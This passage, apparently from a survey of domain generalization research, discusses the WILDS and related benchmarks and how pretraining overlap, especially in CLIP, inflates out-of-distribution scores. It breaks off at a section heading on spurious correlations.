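Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about the datasets in their own suite, pointing out that someone who needed to classify cartoons would label some cartoons. This objection is weaker when labels are expensive or new domains keep appearing. Ecologists set up new wildlife cameras all the time and can't label a training set for each one, and a country that needs a poverty map may have no household surveys to train a model on.

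*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications, chosen with the help of experts in each field. Koh and colleagues consider tests such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs useful for controlled studies but unlike most shifts in deployment.

### How WILDS works

WILDS fixes the training, validation and test domains of each dataset, so it does not use leave-one-domain-out rotation. It also provides an *OOD validation set*, which is labelled data from a distribution that differs from both the training and test distributions, such as photographs from a third group of cameras. Researchers use this set to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. The metric depends on the task. The table gives ERM's scores.

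| Dataset | Task | Domains | Metric | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue | Hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict lab results for molecules | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
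| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in a field | Places and times | Accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Years and regions | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
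| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete a line of code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

CivilComments tests *subpopulation shift*, in which the proportions of known groups change. It does not test domain generalization, because every group also appears in the training data. FMoW combines the two problems. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. ERM got 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, a difference that an average would not show. This difference appeared only when the test images came from later years, so a test of either shift alone would not have revealed it.

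The table doesn't show how often shifts in the field reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop. They left out several shifts that reduced ERM's performance only slightly, including some between product categories and between years in online reviews.

### Telling a shift from a harder test set

As the early tests of dataset bias showed, a gap between ID and OOD accuracy can also reflect a harder target. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions than in others. Dense heads are hard to count even for a model trained on those very fields. To isolate the shift, an experimenter has to keep the test images the same and change only the training data. There are three main options:

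- *Test-to-test:* train a second model on target data only. This is the cleanest comparison, but it needs about as much labelled target data as there is source data, and none of the ten datasets has that much.
- *Mixed-to-test:* add some target data to the training set, usually in place of source data, and test on the rest of the target.
- *Train-to-train:* test the original model on held-out source data. This is cheap, but the test images differ.

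Comparing accuracy on new batches with accuracy on held-out images from the training batches can overstate or understate the loss from distribution shift. On RxRx1, it understated the loss. ERM scored 29.9% on new batches and 35.9% on the held-out images, a gap of 6.0 points, but the mixed-to-test score was 39.8%, which puts the loss at 9.9 points. The held-out images contained slightly more of a cell type on which ERM did poorly, and this hid part of the loss.

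### iWildCam

iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-activated cameras in several countries, with 182 classes, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras to the sets at random: 243 for training, 32 for OOD validation and 48 for testing. The ID test set comes from the training cameras on other days. Each camera has its own background, lighting and regular visitors, so a network can learn to associate a species with a place.

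The metric is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the network's identifications that are correct with the share of the animals it finds, and macro F1 is the plain average over species. A rare species therefore counts as much as the ocellated turkey, the most common animal in the dataset. ERM's macro F1 fell from 47.0 on old cameras to 31.0 on new ones, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs are empty, and a network can classify those correctly without recognizing any animal.

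The ID comparison is train-to-train, which is reasonable because random assignment should make the training and test cameras about equally hard. But ERM scored 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, although it had trained on neither group. Part of this difference comes from the choice of checkpoint and from species that appear in only one of the sets. Even so, the 16-point gap between ID and OOD scores could have been several points larger or smaller with another draw of cameras.

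### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. This is true of half the patches in each set, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the OOD validation data, and the fifth is the target. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most different.

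ERM averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth. The 22.9-point drop in the main table is a train-to-train comparison, which sets accuracy on the training hospitals against accuracy on the fifth. For a fairer comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift accounts for at least 11.9 points, and probably more, since one slide can't represent a whole hospital.

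This result also gives some support to the objection about cartoons. The extra slide added around 5,000 patches, less than 2% of the training data, and raised accuracy by 12 points. None of the three specialised algorithms in the study raised it. A hospital that can afford to have a pathologist annotate one slide should probably do that before trying a specialised algorithm.

Results on the target also vary widely between runs. Across ten random seeds with the same hyperparameters, the standard deviation was 6.4 points, so Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds on this dataset instead of the usual three.

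### What an OOD validation set can and can't do

Leave-one-domain-out selection has to train extra networks on fewer sources. An OOD validation set avoids this, but it uses labels that could have gone into training, such as those from the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. For ERM, selecting on the OOD validation set instead of an ID one raised the target score from 65.8% to 70.3% on Camelyon17 and from 29.8 to 31.0 on iWildCam, though both gains could be due to chance. It made no difference on Amazon or Py150.

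The set is also supposed to help researchers choose between algorithms. The table shows how well it did so.

| Algorithm | Camelyon17: validation hospital | Camelyon17: test hospital | iWildCam: validation cameras | iWildCam: test cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 70.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |
| GroupDRO | 85.5 | 68.4 | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 | 20.2 | 15.1 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 | 37.0 | 32.8 |

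On Camelyon17, the algorithms' ranking on the validation hospital is the reverse of their ranking on the test hospital. On iWildCam, the two rankings agree except for ERM and CORAL, whose scores are close on both sets. This is probably because 32 randomly chosen cameras represent other cameras fairly well, whereas one hospital may have little in common with another, especially one chosen because its images look unusual.

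CORAL's lead of 1.8 on iWildCam could also be due to chance. The margins in WILDS are standard deviations, which have to be divided by the square root of the number of runs before they can be compared with DomainBed's. CivilComments is the only dataset where the three algorithms clearly beat ERM. GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, and CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attribute the latter two gains to their code, which trained the network on more examples from small groups. The comparison somewhat favours ERM, because Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and similar settings for ERM, reused them for the other algorithms, and then tuned only the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM.

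### Why ERM scores 70.3% in one paper and 94.7% in another

In OoD-Bench, ERM gets 94.7 ± 0.1% on Camelyon17. This is 24 points higher than its score in WILDS, and higher even than its WILDS score on the training hospitals, but the two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | WILDS | OoD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fifth hospital | Same official split |
| Selection | OOD validation | OOD validation |
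| Search | 9 settings, then 10 seeds | 20 settings, repeated 3 times |
| Backbone | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 |
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Image size | 96 × 96 | 224 × 224 |
| Augmentation | No colour changes allowed in the matching leaderboard track | A scheme from earlier work on domain generalization |

The first two rows match, so they can't explain the gap. The larger search is also an unlikely cause, since networks that score alike on the validation hospital can differ greatly on the test hospital. The gap doesn't depend on the algorithm either. All 16 algorithms that Ye and colleagues tested scored between 91.2% and 95.5%. CORAL, one of the 16, got 94.2% in their tests and 59.5% in WILDS.

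Pretraining is the most likely cause. A network that starts from random weights learns all its image features from three hospitals, including features tied to their stain colours, while a pretrained one starts with more general features. Augmentation may also have helped. Earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues found that hospitals differ mainly in staining, and that varying the stain colours in training could close the gap on a closely related dataset. If the OoD-Bench scheme changes colours, as DomainBed's does, it imitates the main difference between hospitals. Training the same backbone with and without pretraining, and with and without augmentation, would show how much each contributes.

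Koh and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave Camelyon17 two leaderboard tracks. One bans both pretraining and colour augmentation. The other allows them, and the OoD-Bench result belongs there. A method that scores 90% with a pretrained network has therefore not beaten ERM by 20 points, and may well do worse than ERM under the same rules.

### An early clinical test

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) directly tested two supposed strengths of the sixteen algorithms, ignoring spurious cues and coping with new hospitals. It compared ERM with seven other algorithms on intensive-care records and chest X-rays, using AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

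The intensive-care task was to predict deaths in hospital in the southern United States using records from other regions. ERM scored 0.879, and a model trained on southern patients scored 0.852, so there was no harmful shift for any algorithm to fix. There was a harmful shift in the X-ray task, where networks trained on two American collections scored 0.862 on a collection from outside the United States, compared with 0.894 for a network trained on that collection. None of the seven algorithms beat ERM at predicting eight diagnoses together. On pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM scored 0.718, but the difference could be due to chance.

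Zhang and colleagues then added a spurious feature to the intensive-care records, a copy of the outcome with some of the values flipped. At test time they flipped 90% of the values, so a model that relied on this feature would do worse than chance.

| Average share flipped in training | ERM | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

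The algorithms helped noticeably only when the clue was almost perfect in training, and even then the best one remained below chance. Model selection made a much larger difference. When Zhang and colleagues chose the model on a validation region where the clue was useless, ERM's score in the first row rose from 0.305 to 0.678. They had designed that region to lie between the training and test regions, so the gain shows how much an OOD validation set can help when it exposes the model's reliance on the clue.

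Another experiment resampled patients to create a strong correlation between sex and death. In the training regions, 60% to 80% of the men but only 5% to 15% of the women died, and the pattern was reversed at test. Even with this strong correlation, no algorithm consistently beat ERM.

### Several kinds of input

Most of the tests so far use one kind of input, but many deployed systems combine several. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced MMDG-Bench, which compares ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets under one protocol. They trained 7,402 networks, gave every method the same search budget, and selected models on held-out source data. The table shows average accuracy with several source domains for ERM and two specialised methods, MOOSA and MBCD. MOOSA also trains the network to predict one kind of input from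 another, and MBCD averages weights over training and sometimes withholds an input.

| Dataset | Inputs | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (cooking in three kitchens) | Video, sound | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| HAC (actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures) | Video, sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| HUST motor (faults under four operating conditions) | Vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
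| Three sentiment datasets | Video, sound, text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ERM, but their tables support a somewhat more favourable view. MOOSA beats ERM in all ten multi-source comparisons, counting each combination of inputs separately, by 1.0 to 8.3 points and by 3.5 on average. CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in all ten. No method in the DomainBed study beat ERM that consistently. However, the main tables give no error margins, so MOOSA's one-point lead on sentiment could be chance. MOOSA also scores more than 20 points below a network trained on the target for both HAC and the motors.

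Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on corrupted HAC inputs. Adding wind noise to the audio lowered the scores of all but one of the nine methods by 0.8 to 4.2 points, and blurring the video lowered all nine by 8.0 to 12.8. With blurred video, SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh, so clean scores aren't a reliable basis for choosing a method if the camera lenses are likely to be dirty.

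Removing the sound lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and usually raised it when humans were the target. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 36.5 to 43.9 points. It is unclear how much of this drop is a failure of robustness, because sound alone may reveal little about what someone is doing. A network trained only on the target's sound would provide the missing comparison, for the same reason that Koh and colleagues keep the test set fixed. Dong and colleagues found that randomly withholding inputs during training reduces the drop.

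### Whether rankings carry over from the image suites

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues ran the same 16 algorithms on Camelyon17, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The rank correlation between an algorithm's average score on the last three datasets and its score on Camelyon17 is 0.04, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Without MLDG, which comes last on all four datasets, it is −0.17. The Camelyon17 scores are so close together that much of their order is due to chance, but rankings on the other three datasets don't predict one another well either. The correlation between PACS and Terra Incognita is 0.36, and with 16 algorithms it would have to be about 0.5 to stand out from chance.

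Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another with a similar subject. Terra Incognita and iWildCam both consist of photographs from wildlife cameras. IRM differed from ERM by no more than chance variation on Terra Incognita, which has four cameras, but scored less than half as much as ERM on iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual way of estimating IRM's penalty works poorly when many domains have few images. CORAL had the best average in DomainBed, but it ranked last of four methods on Camelyon17 and trailed ERM by 9.3 points on the molecular dataset.

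In MMDG-Bench, HAC is the dataset most similar to PACS, since its domains include cartoons. The ranking of the nine methods on HAC with video and sound has a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking on EPIC-Kitchens, but only 0.22 with the ranking on the motor data. Rankings may therefore carry over between tasks that share inputs and backbones, but much less to other kinds of data.

CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, shows the sharpest reversal between HAC and EPIC-Kitchens. Without any training on the source domains, its largest version scored 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above the best specialised method, perhaps partly because it had already seen many cartoons. On EPIC-Kitchens it scored 33.0%, almost 27 points below ERM.

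Papers on new methods are starting to use field datasets alongside the image suites. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, the 2026 paper that introduced MESSI, adds iWildCam to four DomainBed datasets as a test with many domains. The WILDS baselines above are poorly suited to such comparisons because they come from networks that are several years old, so researchers have to rerun ERM on the new method's backbone.

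## Checking whether pretraining has already covered the test domain

Rerunning ERM on a new backbone makes the comparison between methods fair, but pretraining may have already covered the target domain. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million captioned images, which very likely included many sketches, paintings and cartoons. An experimenter who fine-tunes it on PACS photos, paintings and cartoons and then tests it on sketches is therefore probably not testing it on a new domain, even though the fine-tuning data contained no sketches.

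CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning, which gives a simple measure of what it already knows. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ that give similar vectors to a picture and its caption. For an image $x$ and a class $y$, let $t_y$ be a phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe". CLIP computes the cosine similarity

$$a(x,y) = \frac{\langle f(x),\, g(t_y)\rangle}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_y)\|}$$

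for every class and picks the class with the highest value. This is *zero-shot* classification. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, report that CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone gets 90.6% on PACS this way. DomainBed's ERM got about 85.5% with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, after training on three of the four domains. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, zero-shot CLIP gets 96.0% on PACS and 88.3% on the sketches alone.

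Pretraining data can overlap with a target domain in several ways:

- *The same images.* Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the nearest neighbours of DomainBed's test images. Some were exact copies.
- *The same style.* The collection may contain no image from PACS but millions of other sketches.
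- *The same classes.* ImageNet's labels teach a network to tell dogs from elephants before it sees any PACS image.

Near-duplicates of test images are the easiest overlap to remove from pretraining data, but they seem to matter least. In a 2023 experiment, CLIP still generalized well after researchers removed them from its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later reported that at least 6.4% of the remaining data was drawings, paintings and other renditions.

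### Frozen and fine-tuned ImageNet backbones

The problem predates CLIP. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet images. *Linear probing* trains only the last layer and so relies on the pretrained features, while fine-tuning changes the whole network. If linear probing does as well as fine-tuning on the target, training on the source domains has probably added few useful features. The table orders the targets by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which here compares the feature statistics of the target images with those of ImageNet.

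| Target | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Linear probing performs best on the three targets closest to ImageNet but falls far behind on the most distant ones. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained weights leak information about the nearby targets.

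Yu and colleagues then tried *self-supervised* weights, which come from training on images without labels. With one such set, MoCo-v2, linear probing got 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning got 57.3%, so the advantage of linear probing disappeared. It also disappeared with a self-supervised vision transformer, but not with a supervised one. They therefore recommend using self-supervised weights or, if the dataset is large enough, training from scratch.

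The comparison is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks. Self-supervised pretraining removes the labels but keeps the images and their styles, so it removes only the overlap in labels. Its features may also be harder for a single linear layer to use. And linear probing can outperform fine-tuning because, as Yu and colleagues note, fine-tuning can distort features that were already good enough for the target.

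Changing the weights changed the rankings of the ten algorithms tested. RSC rose from seventh place to second with both sets of self-supervised weights, while Fishr fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with the transformer. SWAD came first every time. RSC's lead over ERM was 2.2 points with MoCo-v2 but only 0.2 with the transformer, where second and seventh place were 0.4 points apart. The self-supervised rankings also agreed better with the ranking from training from scratch (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.26 for supervised weights). With ten algorithms, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

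Training from scratch avoids the overlap completely but gives low accuracy. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way and got 36.3% on PACS and 7.6% on DomainNet. They conclude that current methods learn little from source data alone. PACS is a harsh test of this, since its three source domains supply only about 7,500 images, and no method could be expected to learn general visual features from so few.

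### Retraining CLIP without drawings

The most direct way to find out what pretraining contributes is to change the pretraining data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for *renditions*, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images:

1. Label 19,000 images from LAION and 12,000 from common test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine texture count as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture count as renditions.
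2. Train classifiers on some of these labels, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images they accept in a validation set are correct.
3. Apply them to a version of LAION with 200 million images and no near-duplicates. This yields 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The remaining images, nearly two thirds of the collection, are too uncertain to use.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the natural images, and again on mixtures of the same size that include renditions.
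5. Use the classifiers to clean the test sets as well.

The table gives the average accuracy on five photographic test sets and seven rendition test sets, all variants of ImageNet or parts of DomainNet.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

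Without renditions in training, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. This is the strongest evidence from the four studies, because the networks were pretrained on the same amount of data and differ only in its content. The 17.8% accuracy on renditions is still far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes, so photographs teach CLIP something about drawings.

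Errors in the filter probably make the effect look too small, because any renditions left in the natural set would have helped the network trained on it. If a strict filter had also made the natural set less varied, accuracy on photographs should have fallen too. It is less certain that the effect extends to full-size CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold at larger sizes because the proportional loss in accuracy was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million images, but the original CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as their largest run.

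Cleaning the datasets showed that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and in DomainNet's real, clipart, painting and infograph domains are in the wrong category, with natural images filed as renditions or the reverse. A network trained on DomainNet's real domain has therefore already trained on some renditions. The network trained on natural images scored 22.0% on the uncleaned rendition sets and 17.8% on the cleaned ones.

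### Sorting test images by alignment

Each of these CLIP runs took several days on four or eight data-centre graphics processors, and another kind of domain would need a new filter and new runs. Teterwak and colleagues leave the backbone alone and divide the test images instead. Their *alignment score* is $a(x,y)$ for an image and its correct label, measured before fine-tuning. They computed it for five DomainBed datasets with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M:

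- *Below 0.15:* discarded, because many of these images have wrong labels.
- *0.15 to 0.21:* "out-of-pretraining".
- *0.21 to 0.40:* "in-pretraining".
- *Above 0.40:* discarded, because the label often appears in the image as text, and CLIP can read.

The cutoff is 0.21 because accuracy starts to rise sharply there. All methods train on the full source domains, so only the scoring changes. The table gives averages over the five datasets. MIRO keeps the fine-tuned features close to the original ones, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original weights.

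| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot OpenCLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Network also trained on the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that recent methods exploit what the backbone learned in pretraining and fail to learn new, general features from the source domains. Their table supports the claim about pretraining better than the claim that the methods fail to learn new features. CLIPood improves on zero-shot classification by 9.0 points on out-of-pretraining images and by 5.7 points on in-pretraining images. On the out-of-pretraining part of PACS, it corrects 62 of the 160 zero-shot mistakes and introduces 15 new ones. On the in-pretraining part, it corrects 70 mistakes and introduces 179.

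The bottom row shows how much alignment reflects the difficulty of the images. CLIPood's accuracy drops by 27.6 points between the two columns, but the network trained on the target domain also drops by 15.2, so over half of CLIPood's drop would probably remain without any domain shift. Terra Incognita accounts for much of the rest. Averaged over the other four datasets, CLIPood trails the target-trained network by 0.4 points on in-pretraining images and by 7.6 on out-of-pretraining ones. On the out-of-pretraining part of Office-Home, CLIPood leads, 63.9% to 61.9%.

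The labels "in" and "out" are also misleading, because the score doesn't measure whether pretraining included an image or its style. Zero-shot CLIP classifies by the same similarities, so a low score for the correct label nearly guarantees poor zero-shot accuracy, whatever caused the low score. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about the cause, and they found several. Objects in low-scoring images tend to be small, such as a car in front of historical buildings. People dominate the out-of-pretraining images in PACS and VLCS, and markers and toys dominate those in Office-Home. Mislabelled images also remain, making up about 12% of the Office-Home images and 23% of the Terra Incognita images they sampled with scores between 0.15 and 0.20.

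DINOv2, another backbone, is a self-supervised network that learned from web images without captions, so OpenCLIP's alignment scores are not direct evidence about its training. After fine-tuning, its accuracy still fell from 87.4% on one part of Office-Home to 58.9% on the other, almost as large a drop as OpenCLIP's. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to similar pretraining data, but the same drop would occur if the images in the lower-scoring part were hard for any network.

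They also split the test images by visual similarity to the nearest LAION image, but this made much less difference on most datasets. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the rest. Having seen a similar picture evidently matters less than having learned to connect such pictures with the right word.

### Making CLIP forget a domain

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* uses an approach between retraining CLIP and leaving it unchanged. It first measures how far out of distribution each benchmark domain is for a network trained on another domain. Domains from the same benchmark cluster together, so leaving out one PACS domain seems to be a smaller shift than moving to a different benchmark. Part of this clustering may come from shared subject matter, since all PACS domains contain the same seven classes.

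The study therefore fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. The score averages how unfamiliar the images and the class names are, and its correlation with performance after fine-tuning is −0.76. The correlation is −0.61 for class names alone but only −0.10 for images alone, so this test is more informative about new classes than about new styles.

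The second experiment uses *unlearning*, which changes a trained network to remove something it has learned. It trains a small classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise using CLIP's features, while training CLIP to make the two indistinguishable. CLIP also continues training on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities. A control network trains only on the captioned images. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

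| Test set | Original | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketch | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, clipart | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet, real | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet, quickdraw | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Compared with the control, accuracy fell by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 0.8 on ImageNet's, so CLIP can't have lost its general ability to recognize sketches. The procedure seems to have damaged its performance on DomainNet images in particular. It also seems to have weakened the model more generally, since the average over the 33 datasets fell by 4.2 points. The resulting network is therefore a poor substitute for one that was never trained on sketches.

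The study fine-tuned the unlearned CLIP on ImageNet. MIRO scored 4.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, but 33.2% against 52.6% on ImageNet-R. This could mean that staying close to pretrained features is harmful once the model has unlearned the relevant domain. But MIRO would also score lower if its classifier could still choose the 800 classes that ImageNet-R lacks. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000 classes, MIRO was slightly ahead.

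The study's own method, CLIP-DCA, scored 62.2% on ImageNet-R. That run also trained on the 595,000 captioned images. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 57.5% when it trains on them too, so the fair lead is 4.7 points, not 9.6. CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, which may restore some of what the unlearning removed.

### When coverage counts as robustness

Broad pretraining is one of the most effective ways to make a system work on its users' images, so a company that wants to sort product drawings has no reason to avoid a backbone pretrained on millions of drawings. Yu and colleagues write that anyone whose aim is test performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available, and that their recommendation applies to comparing what different algorithms learn from the source domains.

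A test with unrestricted pretraining shows whether a complete system handles a given target, while a test with restricted pretraining shows whether a fine-tuning method carries knowledge from the sources to a domain that is new to the whole system. The usual mistake is to use the first test to support a claim that needs the second, as when a method scores 97% on PACS with CLIP and the authors credit the method with generalizing to unseen styles.

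Pretraining coverage also helps only where web data resembles the deployment data. In the MMDG-Bench results described earlier, CLIP without further training did very well on a dataset that includes cartoons but badly on kitchen videos. Hospital scans and factory sensor readings are even less like web data. For such data, testing with restricted pretraining is more realistic, even for someone who cares only about the finished system.

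### Scores in 2026

The table compares recent results that all use ViT-B/16. Every row uses the original CLIP weights except the bottom one, from Teterwak and colleagues, which uses OpenCLIP's.

| Method | Trains on source images | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | No | 96.2 | 82.0 | 57.5 | 33.4 |
| DoP | No | 97.3 | 84.7 | 61.4 | – |
| ERM | Yes | 96.1 | 83.3 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
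| SHED | Yes | 97.6 | 87.7 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | Yes | 98.5 | 93.2 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Network also trained on the target | Yes | 97.2 | 86.2 | 70.4 | 92.4 |

The zero-shot and ERM rows come from *SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026). Its method subtracts each source domain's average image vector from the vectors of that domain's images, so that the results depend less on style.

DoP is the method of Chen and colleagues. It learns artificial style words from text alone, picks the best one for each test image and adjusts it using altered copies of that image. Averaged over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet it gets 82.0%, while Gan and Wei's ERM, which trained on the source domains, averages 80.6%. On these datasets, then, the source images add less than a better use of what CLIP already knows. (Chen and colleagues set the number of style words for each dataset from experimental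 results, which may amount to oracle selection.)

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. The method trains the image encoder to place all images of a class near a fixed text vector for that class. Adding the loss term that pulls a class's images together raises the DomainNet score from 65.9% to 75.8%. The method beats the target-trained network on three of the four datasets, by as much as 7.0 points on Office-Home. This can happen because the weights and training methods differ, but it makes the target-trained row doubtful as an upper limit. The paper's zero-shot CLIP score on DomainNet is 49.7%, almost eight points below Gan and Wei's, so the setups probably differ in other ways too.

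Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that leakage obscures the true gains on these benchmarks. As a partial control, they also tested their method with DINOv2, where it still clearly outperformed linear probing. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so none can leak, but its web images still cover many styles. *PatchGen* (2026) reports that linear probing on DINOv2 gets 93.0% on PACS, compared with the 67.3% that Yu and colleagues got from a supervised ResNet-50. With DINOv2 and SWAD, PatchGen averages 77.3% over five datasets, while a baseline that adjusts only the last layer and the normalization layers averages 77.4%.

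PACS hardly separates methods any more. Zero-shot CLIP, ERM and SHED score within 1.5 points of one another, and fine-tuning with ERM adds nothing to the zero-shot score. Office-Home is nearing the same state, since SHED and two earlier methods in Gan and Wei's table all score 87.7%. DomainNet still leaves room for improvement, but far more in some domains than in others. SHED scores 85.8% on the real photographs and 21.3% on the quickdraw doodles, so improvements on quickdraw would be more informative than another point on the average.

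Terra Incognita separates methods best. ERM gains 27.5 points over zero-shot CLIP there, so the source domains clearly matter, and methods that barely change CLIP do poorly. CoOp, which learns only the wording of the prompt, gets 47.0%. But the dataset is noisy. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* reran ERM with ResNet-50 and got 49.0%, compared with a published 46.1%. Yu and colleagues left the dataset out of their leaderboards because of such fluctuations. Gan and Wei report error margins of at most 0.7 points in their CLIP-based comparison, so a three-point lead may mean more with CLIP than with ResNet-50.

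### What to report about pretraining

A paper that uses a pretrained backbone should let readers check the following:

- *The exact weights*, with the name and size of the pretraining dataset and whether training used labels, captions or neither. "ViT-B/16" alone could mean several very different networks.
- *The zero-shot score for every target domain*, with the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that replacing the usual prompt with "A random style of a [class]" lowered CLIP's VLCS score from 82.8% to 70.3%. For a backbone without a text encoder, linear probing can serve instead.
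- *ERM on the same weights*, with the same tuning.
- *Any other pretrained model involved in training.* Lyou and colleagues list RISE and VL2V under ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but both methods also learn from CLIP's image encoder, so web images influence their scores. Image generators raise the same issue.
- *Known overlap with the target*, separately for copies, styles and classes. If the pretraining data are private, the paper should state that nobody outside can check.
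- *A result with less coverage*, from either a backbone that hasn't seen the target's style or a dataset on which zero-shot accuracy is low. A method whose lead disappears there may still be useful, but the paper should describe it as a way to preserve pretrained knowledge.

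## What a score shows about reliance on spurious correlations

A model can get a high OOD score while relying on a spurious correlation, even when pretraining hasn't covered the target. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them will do well in any new country where cows stand on grass. An OOD score is evidence about reliance on a spurious correlation only if that correlation changed enough between the sources and the target.

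### Accuracy on the line

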